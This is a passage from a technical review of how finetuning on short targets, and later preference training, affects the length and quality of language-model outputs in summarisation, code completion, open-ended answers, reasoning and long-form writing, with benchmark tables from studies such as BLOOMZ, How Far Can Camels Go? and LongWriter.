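| GPT-3 | 68 | 58% | 9% | 28 | 57% | 15% |

T0's CNN summaries were the shortest and by far the least popular. The most common complaints from readers who rejected them were that they were short, or that they included details such as long quotations but left out key points. Some also found them less coherent. Nobody made similar complaints about T0's one-sentence summaries of BBC articles.

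Length does not fully explain GPT-3's lead over the next best model. Goyal and colleagues checked whether that lead grew with the difference in length, and found a weak correlation for CNN (0.17) and almost none for the BBC (0.02). For CNN, though, the next best model was BRIO, so the check did not cover T0's summaries, the ones readers had called too short.

T0's shortfall was also tiny compared with BLOOMZ's on EU laws. T0 wrote 2.7 sentences on average when the prompt asked for three to four, and its 40 words were close to the 46-word average of the human-written summaries it had trained on in the CNN dataset. When a model has trained on the same task at the same length, as T0 had, and the prompt also states the length, as it did here, finetuning on short targets seems to do little harm beyond making the model imitate targets that readers may find too brief.

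Automatic scores do not reveal that problem. On 500 older CNN articles, T0 had a ROUGE-L score of 28.5 and GPT-3 had 24.7. For one-sentence BBC summaries, the scores were 35.8 and 20.6. GPT-3 scored higher on only one of the four datasets, Newsroom, which was also the only one absent from T0's finetuning data. ROUGE gives higher scores to summaries that resemble the reference in length and wording, and T0 had trained on references of the same kind. If the references are shorter than readers want, a model can score higher by writing summaries that are too short.

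### Later evidence on summary length

Studies from 2023 found similar differences with Flan-T5, a version of T5 finetuned on a larger mixture of tasks than T0's. *USB* (2023) introduced a summarisation benchmark and compared ChatGPT with a Flan-T5 finetuned on that benchmark. For summaries focused on a given topic, Flan-T5 averaged 46 words and ChatGPT 110. Flan-T5 scored better on automatic metrics, but people mostly preferred ChatGPT's summaries for both relevance and accuracy. Flan-T5 may have learned to write short summaries from the benchmark's own summaries rather than from its earlier multitask finetuning.

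*Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (2023) describes a case closer to that of BLOOMZ, because Flan-T5's summaries were noticeably short on a specialised task. They averaged two to three sentences, far fewer than GPT-3's. The researchers thought they looked far worse and did not evaluate them further, so the difference in quality is only an impression.

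Short summaries mostly lose coverage. *DecipherPref* (2023) analysed people's choices between pairs of news summaries and found that people tended to favour longer summaries and dislike very short ones. The short summaries also tended to cover little of the source, often leaving out its main content. This is a correlation, and people may prefer longer summaries for other reasons, but it fits the complaints that T0's summaries missed key points.

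Training on the same preference can lengthen a model's output. In *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2023), a Flan-T5 trained further on GPT-4's rankings of summaries wrote longer ones. Adjusting the search for the most probable output did not remove the difference. The researchers suspected that Flan-T5 had learned GPT-4's preference for longer summaries. That preference was moderate, with a correlation of 0.24 between a summary's length and its rank. In 20 pairs where GPT-3.5's summary was longer than Flan-T5's, GPT-4 preferred Flan-T5's in nine.

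Finetuning on long summaries does not make a model worse at writing them. *ZeroSCROLLS* (2023) tested models on GovReport, a set of US government reports whose reference summaries run to several hundred words. GPT-4, given only an instruction, had a ROUGE score of 26.3, while a model finetuned on the dataset had 41.0. As with T0, part of that lead may come from imitating the style of the references, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that finetuning itself makes summaries too short.

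### When a short summary is the right one

Many readers want a one-sentence summary in a news feed or a list of search results, and T0's training on short targets did no visible harm there. *DecipherPref* also found that the preference for longer summaries was weaker for Reddit posts than for news, and recommended fitting the length to the task. Making every summary longer would fix the ones that are too short but make others too long. A summariser needs to write at several lengths and recognise which one the reader wants.

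Training on short summaries can improve a model's long ones if each input states which length to write. *Multi-LexSum* (2022) introduced a collection of civil rights lawsuits with summaries of up to three lengths for each case. It trained BART, an encoder-decoder model, to write all three, and began each input with "summary: long", "summary: short" or "summary: tiny". The long summaries scored 11% to 17% higher on automatic measures than those of a BART trained on long summaries alone. The model trained on all three lengths had more training steps, but extra steps did not improve the other model. Every case has a long summary, so the gain came from training on shorter summaries of the same lawsuits.

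This fits the argument that short targets cause problems mainly when the input doesn't indicate the target length. The labels gave BART separate cues for stopping early and for continuing, so it did not need to average over the three lengths.

With models that follow instructions well, the prompt can control summary length without special training. In Goyal and colleagues' study, GPT-3 kept to the requested number of sentences 98% of the time. Counting sentences is a fairly loose test, since GPT-3's sentences were much longer than T0's. *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization* (2025) therefore also measured length in words, characters, tokens and bullet points. Its methods include asking for a length in the prompt, starting the model's answer with a restatement of the instruction, and automatically asking for a revision when the summary misses the target.

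## Code completion

Researchers can test a program by running it, whereas they score translations and summaries by their resemblance to a reference text. A short function therefore counts as much as a long one if it works, but fails if it breaks off halfway. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, BLOOMZ wrote shorter programs than BLOOM and solved fewer problems. Muennighoff and colleagues say short targets caused both the brevity and the lower scores on tasks that require writing. This explanation is doubtful for code, because BLOOMZ may instead have lost some of BLOOM's programming ability.

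### How HumanEval works

OpenAI researchers introduced HumanEval in 2021. Each of its 164 problems consists of the start of a Python function and a docstring, a note that describes what the function should do and often includes examples. The model writes the rest, and the result is correct only if it passes all of the problem's automated tests.

The score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k generated programs is correct. Muennighoff and colleagues generated n = 200 programs per problem. If c of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is:

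pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, so the fraction is the chance that a random choice of k programs includes no correct one. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. At k = 1, a problem's score is the share of its programs that are correct. At k = 100, one correct program among the 200 gives a problem a score of 50%, because a random half of the programs has an even chance of including it. So pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@100 is closer to the share of problems it can solve at all.

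The researchers sampled at temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 and reported the best result. A temperature T raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so values below 1 favour the most probable tokens. If EOS has a probability of 60% and one other token has the rest, a temperature of 0.2 raises EOS to 88%. If EOS starts at 40% instead, it drops to 12%. At each step, the researchers also kept only the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, which usually rules out EOS when its probability is only a few percent. With these settings, a slight tendency to stop early may not affect a program, but a strong one becomes stronger.

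A program ended at the EOS token or at a return statement followed by a new line. A return statement gives the function's result and is usually its last line. This rule helps base models, which may otherwise keep writing after the function is complete. It also means a high stopping probability can do harm only before the function is finished.

### Scores before and after finetuning

The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, scored 15.52% at pass@1 and 55.45% at pass@100. After finetuning on xP3, it scored 12.06% and 48.44%. BLOOMZ-P3, which was finetuned on P3, an English-only dataset without code, scored 6.13% and 18.73%.

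Smaller models did not show the same consistent loss from finetuning on xP3:

| Parameters | BLOOM: pass@1 | BLOOMZ: pass@1 | BLOOM: pass@100 | BLOOMZ: pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 0.82% | 2.18% | 5.91% | 9.00% |
| 1.1 billion | 2.48% | 2.63% | 9.62% | 11.68% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.03% | 4.38% | 12.75% | 16.09% |
| 3 billion | 6.48% | 6.29% | 20.43% | 19.06% |
| 7.1 billion | 7.73% | 8.06% | 29.47% | 27.49% |
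| 176 billion | 15.52% | 12.06% | 55.45% | 48.44% |

The three smallest models improved on both measures. All the BLOOMZ models in the table were finetuned on the same collection, so short targets do not always lower coding scores. The 1.7-billion-parameter model improved even with four times as many finetuning tokens as the largest model, so more finetuning did not always do more damage either. Small models may have gained more from xP3's programming tasks than they lost from any tendency to end their output too early.

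The largest model's pass@1 score also drops modestly, by 3.5 points, equivalent to fewer than six of the 164 problems.

A later test casts further doubt on whether finetuning lowered the score. In *OCTOPACK*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured 15.6% for BLOOMZ on the same problems, almost exactly BLOOM's original score. They added an explicit instruction to each problem, but thought the higher score probably came from their more careful processing of the outputs. They did not include BLOOM in the comparison, and its score might also have risen with this processing, so finetuning may still have done some harm. But prompting and output processing can evidently change the score as much as finetuning appeared to.

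### How much shorter BLOOMZ's programs are

The paper by Muennighoff and colleagues gives two conflicting figures for length. According to the main text, BLOOMZ uses 70% fewer characters than BLOOM. According to the appendix, BLOOM uses 70% more than BLOOMZ, which is a much smaller difference. The averages support the appendix:

| | BLOOM's programs | BLOOMZ's programs | Code targets in xP3 |
|---|---|---|---|
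| Average characters | 247 | 144 | 531 |
| Average comments | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.85 |

BLOOMZ's programs are therefore about 42% shorter than BLOOM's, not 70%.

Some of the missing text was comments, which are notes for human readers and don't affect whether a program works. The two comments in the paper's example of BLOOM's code average 46 characters. At that length, the missing comments would account for about 30 characters of the 103-character difference between the two models' code.

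BLOOMZ's programs are also not especially short for the task. HumanEval's own solutions average 181 characters, according to Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues. On average, BLOOMZ's programs are 20% shorter than those solutions, and BLOOM's are 36% longer. But concise functions and unfinished ones can have the same average length. Researchers could measure early stopping directly by counting the failed programs that end before returning a result.

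Shorter code can be better, as in the pair of programs that Muennighoff and colleagues chose as an illustration. The task is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Both programs first sort the list, so that the closest numbers are next to each other. BLOOMZ's program then has only one more line, which subtracts each number from the next and returns True if any gap is below the threshold.

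BLOOM writes a loop with two comments and calculates each gap like this:

`distance = numbers[i] - numbers[i + 1]`

The researchers describe both programs as correct, but BLOOM's subtracts in the wrong order. In the docstring's first example, the list is 1.0, 2.0, 3.0, the threshold is 0.5 and the right answer is False. BLOOM's program calculates 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.0, which is below 0.5, and returns True. Because the list is in ascending order, the distances it calculates are never positive, so the program returns True for every list of two or more numbers if the threshold is positive. It gets the second example right only because the answer there is True.

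BLOOMZ's program gets both examples right. In the first, each gap is 1.0, so the program returns False. In the second, the list contains 2.8 and 3.0. The gap between them is 0.2, which is below the threshold of 0.3, so the program returns True. The longer program continues past its first return statement, so the researchers must have applied their stopping rule less literally than they describe.

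The code targets in xP3 do not obviously explain why BLOOMZ writes so little. They average 531 characters, more than three times the length of the programs BLOOMZ writes, and contain comments about as often as BLOOM's code does. If BLOOMZ had learned program length from these targets, it should have written longer programs than BLOOM. If it did not, its brevity would have to come from xP3's other tasks, most of which have single-sentence targets.

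However, a minority of long programs could produce a high average even if most code targets were short. xP3 also includes code tasks that need only a few characters, such as naming a function or estimating its time complexity. BLOOMZ may therefore have learned some of its brevity from code tasks that did not involve writing a program.

### Forgetting as a rival explanation

Finetuning changes the parameters that hold what a model learned in pretraining, and nothing in the loss preserves skills that the finetuning data does not use. Researchers call the resulting damage catastrophic forgetting. Code made up about 11% of BLOOM's pretraining text, but finetuning on P3 did not train the model on any code, which could explain why BLOOMZ-P3 scored so badly.

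The comparison with BLOOMZ supports this. The two models had the same base and number of finetuning steps, but BLOOMZ's data included code and text in many languages. BLOOMZ scored about twice as high at pass@1 and more than two and a half times as high at pass@100.

The fall at pass@100 is hard to explain by occasional early stopping. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts and random early stopping ruins half of those successes, its success rate falls to 5%, but it still has an over 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts. BLOOMZ-P3's pass@100 was 37 points below BLOOM's, which is equivalent to 60 of the 164 problems. Either BLOOMZ-P3 stopped too early in almost every attempt at many problems, or it could no longer write the solutions. Finetuning might also have made its attempts more alike, so extra attempts helped less.

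mT0 provides another clue. Its base model, mT5, had no code in its pretraining, and mT0 solved none of the HumanEval problems even though it was finetuned on xP3. The coding tasks in xP3 were evidently not enough to teach programming from scratch, so BLOOMZ must owe most of its skill to BLOOM. xP3's code probably helped by preserving that skill.

The comparison between BLOOMZ and BLOOMZ-P3 still does not isolate forgetting, because removing code from the finetuning data also removes long targets. BLOOMZ-P3 may therefore have had a stronger bias toward short outputs too. The published lengths cover only BLOOM and BLOOMZ, so they do not show whether it did.

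Le Scao and colleagues also suspect that BLOOMZ failed to improve on BLOOM at coding because xP3 contains little pure code completion. They compare it with a 12-billion-parameter Codex model, finetuned only on code, which scored 28.81% at pass@1, almost twice BLOOM's score with about a fifteenth of the parameters. A lack of relevant training can explain why BLOOMZ did not improve, but a fall in its score would need a further cause, such as forgetting or early stopping.

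BLOOMZ's results in other programming languages also suggest that length was not its main difficulty. Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues found that it solved 18.4% of the problems in Java, where the reference solutions average 259 characters, compared with 15.6% in Python, where they average 181. If early stopping caused most of its failures, it should have done worse in Java. Its scores were lower in Go, C++ and Rust, which also have longer solutions, but its finetuning data contained no Go or Rust.

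Newer studies show that models can forget general coding skills even when they are finetuned on code. In *RAG or Fine-tuning?* (2025), finetuning on a company's code repository reduced pass@1 by an average of 24.1% on HumanEval and 11.7% on MBPP, another set of Python problems. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) finetuned a 7-billion-parameter code model on a 75,000-example dataset of coding instructions. After training on 5% of the dataset, the model already scored at least as high on HumanEval as it did at many later points in the finetuning. Further training changed the score unevenly and tended to weaken the model's ability to fill gaps in existing code.

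Finetuning does not always cause forgetting. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write FORM, a specialised language for algebra, and its HumanEval score fell only slightly, from 63.4% to 62.8%. The researchers credit a method that trains only 0.5% of the parameters, whereas the finetuning of BLOOMZ updated the whole model.

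None of these studies separates forgetting from early stopping. A simple test for BLOOMZ would be to block the EOS token on HumanEval until the function returns a result. Its score should recover if it merely stops too soon, but not if it has lost the ability to write the program. Muennighoff and colleagues measured the effect of a minimum generation length on translation scores, but not on HumanEval.

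### Target length and subject matter in other models

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) finetuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on one instruction dataset at a time. Their HumanEval results allow a rough comparison of the effects of target length and subject matter. The table shows some of the datasets and their average target length in tokens.

| Finetuning data | Target length | pass@1 | pass@10 |
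|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.2% | 28.6% |
| SuperNI | 39 | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Flan V2 | 31 | 9.0% | 16.8% |
| Unnatural Instructions | 24 | 14.4% | 23.9% |
| Alpaca | 65 | 14.6% | 29.9% |
| Code-Alpaca | 68 | 21.3% | 34.2% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 162 | 15.1% | 36.6% |

Like most of xP3, SuperNI and Flan V2 consist largely of older language benchmarks that researchers rewrote as instructions. Finetuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on either dataset caused a similarly large drop in coding scores. Its pass@10 fell from 20.5% to 12.1% after SuperNI and to 12.9% after Flan V2.

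Across the twelve individual datasets in the study, models finetuned on longer targets tended to score higher on coding, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between target length and pass@10. This is consistent with short targets harming code completion, but the datasets differ in much more than length. Several of those with long targets contain answers from stronger models or conversations in which users asked for programming help.

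Fairly short targets can improve coding if they are about code. Alpaca and Code-Alpaca have targets of nearly equal length, written by the same OpenAI model, but Code-Alpaca concentrates on programming. Finetuning on Code-Alpaca raised pass@1 by 6.7 points more than finetuning on Alpaca did, and pass@10 by 4.3 points more, although Code-Alpaca has fewer than half as many examples.

GPT4-Alpaca uses the same instructions as Alpaca, but GPT-4 wrote its answers, which are two and a half times as long. Its pass@10 was 6.7 points higher than Alpaca's, but its pass@1 was only 0.5 points higher. The gain could come from longer answers, better answers or both. Unnatural Instructions has shorter targets than SuperNI but did far less damage, so length alone can't explain the differences between datasets.

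Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues came closer to separating length from subject matter. They added code data from xP3x, an extended version of xP3, to the finetuning data for StarCoder, a 16-billion-parameter model that already specialised in code. They then tested how well it wrote Python functions and how well it explained them. In the explanation test, a model describes a function in words and then rebuilds it from its own description. The score is the pass@1 of the rebuilt function.

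All the mixtures below include OASST, a collection of conversations with mostly non-code answers. CommitPackFT pairs code changes with the programmers' short descriptions of them, and the Self-Instruct data consists of coding exercises that StarCoder generated.

| Added to OASST | Writing functions | Explaining functions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.4% | 34.5% |
| xP3x code data | 45.0% | 28.4% |
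| Self-Instruct | 46.2% | 28.7% |
| CommitPackFT | 46.2% | 35.1% |
| CommitPackFT and xP3x code data | 45.9% | 29.5% |

Adding the xP3x data lowered the explanation score by about six points in both comparisons, but it hardly affected how well the model wrote functions. The researchers attribute the weaker explanations to the many short targets in xP3x, which biased the model towards short answers. They found the same weakness in BLOOMZ, which scored 14.7% on explaining Python functions. Its explanations were often too short to specify what the function did.

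However, the Self-Instruct data, whose targets are code, lowered the explanation score almost as much, possibly by making the model less likely to answer in words. The xP3x result therefore doesn't prove that short targets caused the drop. The scores for writing functions are more informative. On a model with strong coding skills, finetuning data with many short targets did little harm to code completion as long as the data was about code.

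## Open-ended answers, reasoning and long documents

Explanations and essays have no fixed length, so short targets affect them more than code, where a function is complete once it returns a result. Most of the evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, when researchers finetuned the same base model on different data and compared the answers.

### Target length and open-ended answers

Wang and colleagues also tested their twelve finetuned versions of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions of the kind people give to chatbots. For each instruction, GPT-4 compared each model's answer with one from Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the percentage of a model's answers that GPT-4 preferred. The original table gives no unit for target length, but the paper's discussion of ShareGPT implies tokens.

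| Finetuning data | Where the targets came from | Target length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnatural Instructions | Davinci-002 | 23.6 | 8.4% |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 29.3 | 5.0% |
| Flan V2 | Older benchmarks | 31.2 | 3.2% |
| SuperNI | Older benchmarks | 38.7 | 4.2% |
| Baize | ChatGPT talking to itself | 52.8 | 21.9% |
| Chain-of-thought set | Benchmarks with worked steps | 53.2 | 6.0% |
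| Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 64.6 | 21.9% |
| Code-Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 67.8 | 15.8% |
| Dolly | People | 91.3 | 13.7% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 161.8 | 63.1% |
| Open Assistant | People | 212.5 | 58.1% |
| ShareGPT | Chatbot conversations that users shared | 357.8 | 70.5% |

The three datasets with the longest targets led to win rates of 58% or more, and none of the others reached 22%. Across all twelve, the rank correlation between target length and win rate is 0.81. Flan V2 and SuperNI, which resemble xP3 most closely, came last.

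Target length can't fully explain the differences in win rate. Baize and the chain-of-thought set have targets of almost the same length, but Baize's win rate is more than three times as high, probably because its conversations look more like the test. Dolly's targets are 41% longer than Alpaca's, yet its win rate is lower.

Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca give the cleanest comparison, because they differ only in the answers they were finetuned on. Finetuning on GPT-4's longer answers almost tripled the win rate. But those answers were also better than the Davinci-003 answers used for Alpaca, and GPT-4 was judging a model trained to imitate it.

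A larger model did not make up for the difference in finetuning data. LLaMA with 65 billion parameters won 43.4% of its comparisons after finetuning on a mixture of four datasets with human-written answers or instructions. The 7-billion-parameter version won 62.4% after finetuning on ShareGPT.

That four-part mixture also gives a rough idea of what happens when short targets dilute long ones. It combines Open Assistant's 34,795 examples with about 215,000 much shorter-target examples from Flan V2, the chain-of-thought set and Dolly. A 13-billion-parameter model finetuned on Open Assistant alone had a win rate of 58.1%, compared with 35.0% for one finetuned on the mixture. However, the added data raised the score on school maths problems from 15.0% to 38.5%.

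### How far the judge rewards length

The win rates depend on GPT-4's judgement, which there is reason to doubt. Wang and colleagues counted the unique tokens in each 13-billion-parameter model's answers and found that the average count correlated with the win rate at 0.96. They did not think GPT-4 was merely counting tokens, because it does well at other tasks, but they concluded that its preferences reflect more than the models' ability.

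A correlation this high is hard to interpret, because a short answer may also be a bad one. If someone asks for an essay and gets one sentence, a fair judge would mark it down. The count also ignores repeated tokens, so a model couldn't raise it by repeating words.

GPT-4 gave a higher win rate to a 7-billion-parameter model, finetuned on data that included answers from OpenAI's models, than to the 65-billion-parameter model finetuned on the human mixture. But eighteen researchers and students who judged answers to 332 instructions found the larger model's answers acceptable more often. Acceptable meant answering the request without significant errors or repetition.

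Ye, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *FLASK*, tested length bias directly. They had GPT-3.5 make its own answers to 89 very hard questions wordier without changing the content, then checked how often GPT-4 gave both versions the same score. GPT-4 was least consistent when it gave one overall score, more consistent with a scoring guide for each skill, and most consistent with a checklist written for the particular question. They left out the scores for completeness and conciseness, which ought to depend on length.

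AlpacaEval asks for an overall preference, so it is closer to the least reliable of these methods. Ye and colleagues also found that its baseline, Davinci-003, often gave short answers that did not fully address the request, so a longer answer could win because it was better.

The bias probably exaggerates the differences between datasets, but there is better evidence than a win rate for Flan V2's poor result. Ye and colleagues scored five of the models that Wang and colleagues had finetuned, using 1,740 questions and tasks from 122 datasets. GPT-4 was given a reference answer and rated each model's answer from 1 to 5 on the skills the question or task required. In a separate check on 200 of the tasks, scores produced this way correlated with human scores at 0.73.

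The Flan V2 model scored below the others on most skills. When Ye and colleagues kept only the tasks with reference answers of fewer than five words, the model did about as well as the others. They concluded that its low scores came from a failure to write long answers rather than a lack of underlying ability.

This comparison is useful because it tests the same model at different required lengths, but the tasks differ too. A three-word answer leaves less room for weak explanation or organisation to show, so the gap might have narrowed anyway. Finetuning again on Flan V2 with its targets rewritten as longer answers would separate the two explanations, but Ye and colleagues left that experiment for later work. Because they reused existing models, their result isn't an independent replication of the low win rate.

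### Reasoning and worked steps

A model that writes out its reasoning has to produce longer outputs, so finetuning on short targets might harm it. Wang and colleagues tested this with GSM, a set of school maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard. They ran each test both with prompt examples that gave only the answer and with examples that also showed the steps leading to it, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.

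| Finetuning data | Target length | GSM: answer only | GSM: with steps | BIG-Bench Hard: answer only | BIG-Bench Hard: with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.0% | 14.5% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| Flan V2 | 31.2 | 3.0% | 20.0% | 41.7% | 40.8% |
| SuperNI | 38.7 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Chain-of-thought set | 53.2 | 12.5% | 40.0% | 38.7% | 41.9% |
| Alpaca | 64.6 | 7.0% | 9.5% | 36.0% | 36.6% |
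| Open Assistant | 212.5 | 5.0% | 15.0% | 35.9% | 39.6% |
| ShareGPT | 357.8 | 6.0% | 27.0% | 23.1% | 40.4% |

Finetuning on SuperNI sharply lowered scores when the prompt included worked steps, from 14.5% to 4.0% on GSM and from 39.3% to 4.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. Finetuning on the chain-of-thought set, whose targets are only about 15 tokens longer on average, raised the GSM score to 40.0%.

For maths, worked steps seem to matter much more than length. Alpaca's targets are longer than those in the chain-of-thought set, but they lowered the GSM score. Open Assistant's are four times as long and made almost no difference. Flan V2 has shorter targets than SuperNI and still raised the score, perhaps because it includes a small share of the chain-of-thought data. Across all twelve datasets, the rank correlation between target length and GSM score is 0.49, well below the 0.81 for open-ended answers.

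Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that finetuning on most of the datasets may make the model forget how to write worked solutions, because those datasets contain few or none. They also suspect that a dataset helps most when it contains many examples of the tested task, so some of the gain from the chain-of-thought set may come from practice at similar problems.

Small differences in the GSM column mean little because Wang and colleagues used only 200 problems. The drop from 14.5% to 4.0% is from 29 correct answers to 8, but Open Assistant and the base model differ by one correct answer.

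Missing steps can't fully explain the results on BIG-Bench Hard. The 7-billion-parameter SuperNI model got 37.4% right when the prompt asked only for answers, but 3.3% when the prompt included worked steps. The scoring program looked for the phrase "So the answer is" and took the next word. If the phrase was missing, it treated the whole response as the answer. A model that skipped the steps and went straight to the answer should therefore still have scored about 37%.

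So the model must usually have written something other than a bare answer. It may have stopped after the first sentence of reasoning, before giving any answer, as one would expect if it had learned to stop early. But a response with a badly worded final sentence would fail in the same way. Measuring the length of the failed responses would show which happened more often.

The 13-billion-parameter SuperNI model provides weak evidence here because it scored only 9.4% even when it had to give just the answer. Neither short outputs nor missing steps can explain that score, so something else, perhaps the format of its answers, lowered it.

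Finetuning on long targets also lowered some scores. ShareGPT lowered the answer-only score on BIG-Bench Hard from 37.1% to 23.1%. On TyDiQA, a test in 11 languages where the model has to find a short answer in a passage, ShareGPT lowered the base model's score from 43.2 to 30.5, while SuperNI raised it to 50.2.

Wang and colleagues attribute the losses on TyDiQA to a lack of multilingual data, which may be part of the cause. But GPT4-Alpaca scored 23.5 and Alpaca 31.1 after training on the same instructions. TyDiQA is scored by F1, which falls when a correct answer includes extra words, so GPT4-Alpaca's lower score is probably due in part to its longer answers.

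### How finetuning data limits long documents

The same problem appeared at a much larger scale in models that could read more than 100,000 tokens of input but could not write a long article. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight leading models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, with requests such as "Write a 10000-word article on the history of the Roman Empire". None could write more than about 2,000 words. In a public log of ChatGPT conversations, more than 1% of prompts asked for over 2,000 words.

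They suspected the finetuning data and tested this with GLM-4-9B, a base model with 9 billion parameters that can handle 128,000 tokens. They made three datasets from 180,000 chat examples by removing every example with an answer longer than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. They then finetuned the base model on each dataset and asked the resulting models for texts of 500 to 4,000 words.

| Longest answer in the finetuning data | Share of examples kept | Longest output, approximately |
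|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | 1,800 words |

Output lengths closely followed the cap in the finetuning data, even though GLM-4-9B was pretrained on far longer texts. This strengthens the case from the translation experiments by Variš and Bojar, whose models had never processed a sequence outside a narrow range of lengths. The prompts also stated the required length, so the short outputs were not just a result of the length being unstated.

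Raising the cap from 1,000 to 2,000 words added only about 3,400 examples, or 1.9% of the data, and the longest output doubled.

Bai and colleagues used eight instructions at each of four lengths, so only eight prompts asked the third model for more than its 2,000-word cap. Half the instructions were in Chinese, for which they counted characters instead of words. They tested three caps on one base model. The figures of 600, 900 and 1,800 are therefore best read as rough, but the trend is too strong to be explained by chance variation between eight prompts.

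Most of the examples with very long answers are presumably requests for stories, reports and articles, so the cap also left the 500-word model with fewer training examples of these kinds of writing. Truncating the long answers instead of removing those examples would have isolated the effect of length better, but it would also have taught the model to stop in the middle of a text.

### Adding 6,000 long examples

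Bai and colleagues then added long examples to the training data. Since no available model would write them in a single response, they had GPT-4o plan each text paragraph by paragraph, with a word count for each, and then write the paragraphs in order with the earlier ones in its context. This method, AgentWrite, extended GPT-4o's longest outputs from about 2,000 words to about 20,000. They used it to produce 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words and mixed these with the original 180,000 examples.

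To test the result, they collected 120 user prompts that each specify a length. If the request is for *l* words and the output has *m*, the length score is:

score = 100 × max(0, 1 − (*l*/*m* − 1)/2) if the output is too short

score = 100 × max(0, 1 − (*m*/*l* − 1)/3) if it is too long

An output half as long as requested scores 50, and one that is a third as long or less scores 0.

| Requested length | Prompts | Original data | With 6,000 long examples | With 6,000 long web texts |
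|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 words | 26 | 83.8 | 83.9 | 80.1 |
| 500 to 2,000 | 36 | 77.8 | 75.6 | 77.9 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 31 | 25.7 | 76.0 | 18.1 |
| Over 4,000 | 27 | 0 | 80.3 | 0 |

With the original data, every output for a request for more than 4,000 words was at most about a third of the requested length. The additional examples made up only 3% of the new mixture, but they raised the length score for these requests to 80.3. They hardly changed the scores for short requests, which fits the argument that a model can learn several lengths if the prompt distinguishes them. GPT-4o also rated the quality of the texts higher, at 82.3 out of 100, up from 77.1, although it had written the long examples.

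The new limit was between 10,000 and 20,000 words. Bai and colleagues blame this limit, too, on a shortage of data, since fewer than 100 examples had 20,000 words or more.

Long targets seem to be necessary for long outputs but not sufficient. For the version in the last column of the table, Bai and colleagues took 6,000 texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words from pretraining data and had a model write an instruction for each. These targets are as long as AgentWrite's, but training on them did not lengthen the outputs at all.

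Bai and colleagues give two reasons: many of the texts were messy web pages, and the instructions did not resemble those of real users. The second seems more relevant to length. A model can learn to write 10,000 words for one kind of prompt and still write 1,000 for another. If the invented instructions seldom stated a word count, for example, the model would have had little chance to connect a requested word count with a long text.

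They also found that averaging the loss within each example first, as the BLOOMZ recipe does, made the model worse at long tasks, so they averaged over all target tokens instead.

### A model that did not become briefer

Finetuning on short answers does not always shorten a model's output. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) wanted shorter answers because generating each token uses energy. They finetuned Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft chat model with about 4 billion parameters, on short answers from two question-answering datasets, Dolly and GooAQ, and expected it to learn the length of the answers as well as the content.

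The model's answers got longer after finetuning. Poddar and colleagues found that the average ratio of answer length to reference answer length was 1.24 times as high as before on Dolly and 1.26 times as high on GooAQ.

This result is less surprising given how much the model wrote before finetuning. Phi-3-mini averaged 1,445 tokens on Dolly, where the reference answers averaged 68, and 1,334 on GooAQ, where they averaged 27. Poddar and colleagues cut off every answer at about 2,000 tokens, so the model must often have hit the limit to average this much. It had trouble stopping at all, and much of what the Phi-3 models wrote was irrelevant to the question.

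Two details of the set-up may have contributed. The prompts marked the question and the response with plain headings, whereas a chat model normally learns to stop within a particular chat format. The researchers also applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens that have already occurred, including the full stop. A model that ends sentences less often has fewer natural places to end its answer.

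Poddar and colleagues suggest that the finetuning was too small to change behavior learned in pretraining, or that it disrupted how the model stops. They do not say whether the loss included the EOS token. If it didn't, the model would have learned what short answers contain without learning to stop after them, which would easily explain the result.

The scale of the finetuning seems a weaker explanation. They trained for 100 passes through the data, although they used LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Shi, Kou and Zhou also finetuned small chat models on short factual answers, and the models' median response length fell by almost 90%. The Phi-3-mini result suggests that short targets shorten outputs only when the model learns from their EOS tokens.

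### How preference training lengthens answers

Since 2022, developers have usually followed finetuning on targets with preference training. People or a judge model compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developers train the model to give answers like the preferred one more often. If the judges tend to choose the longer answer, the model can learn to write more, even though nobody asked for longer answers.

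Direct preference optimisation, a common method, shows how this affects stopping. For a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *r*, its loss is:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(*w*)/P₀(*w*)) − log(P(*r*)/P₀(*r*))])

P is the probability the model now gives the whole answer, and P₀ is the probability it gave before preference training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

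Suppose the rejected answer stops after two sentences and the preferred one continues for six. Training lowers the probability of the rejected answer, including its EOS after the second sentence, and raises the probability of the preferred answer, including its third sentence. Over many such pairs, the probability of stopping falls.

An answer's log-probability is also the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Unlike the BLOOMZ loss, the standard formula does not divide this sum by length, so a long preferred answer has more tokens where a small change can reduce the loss.

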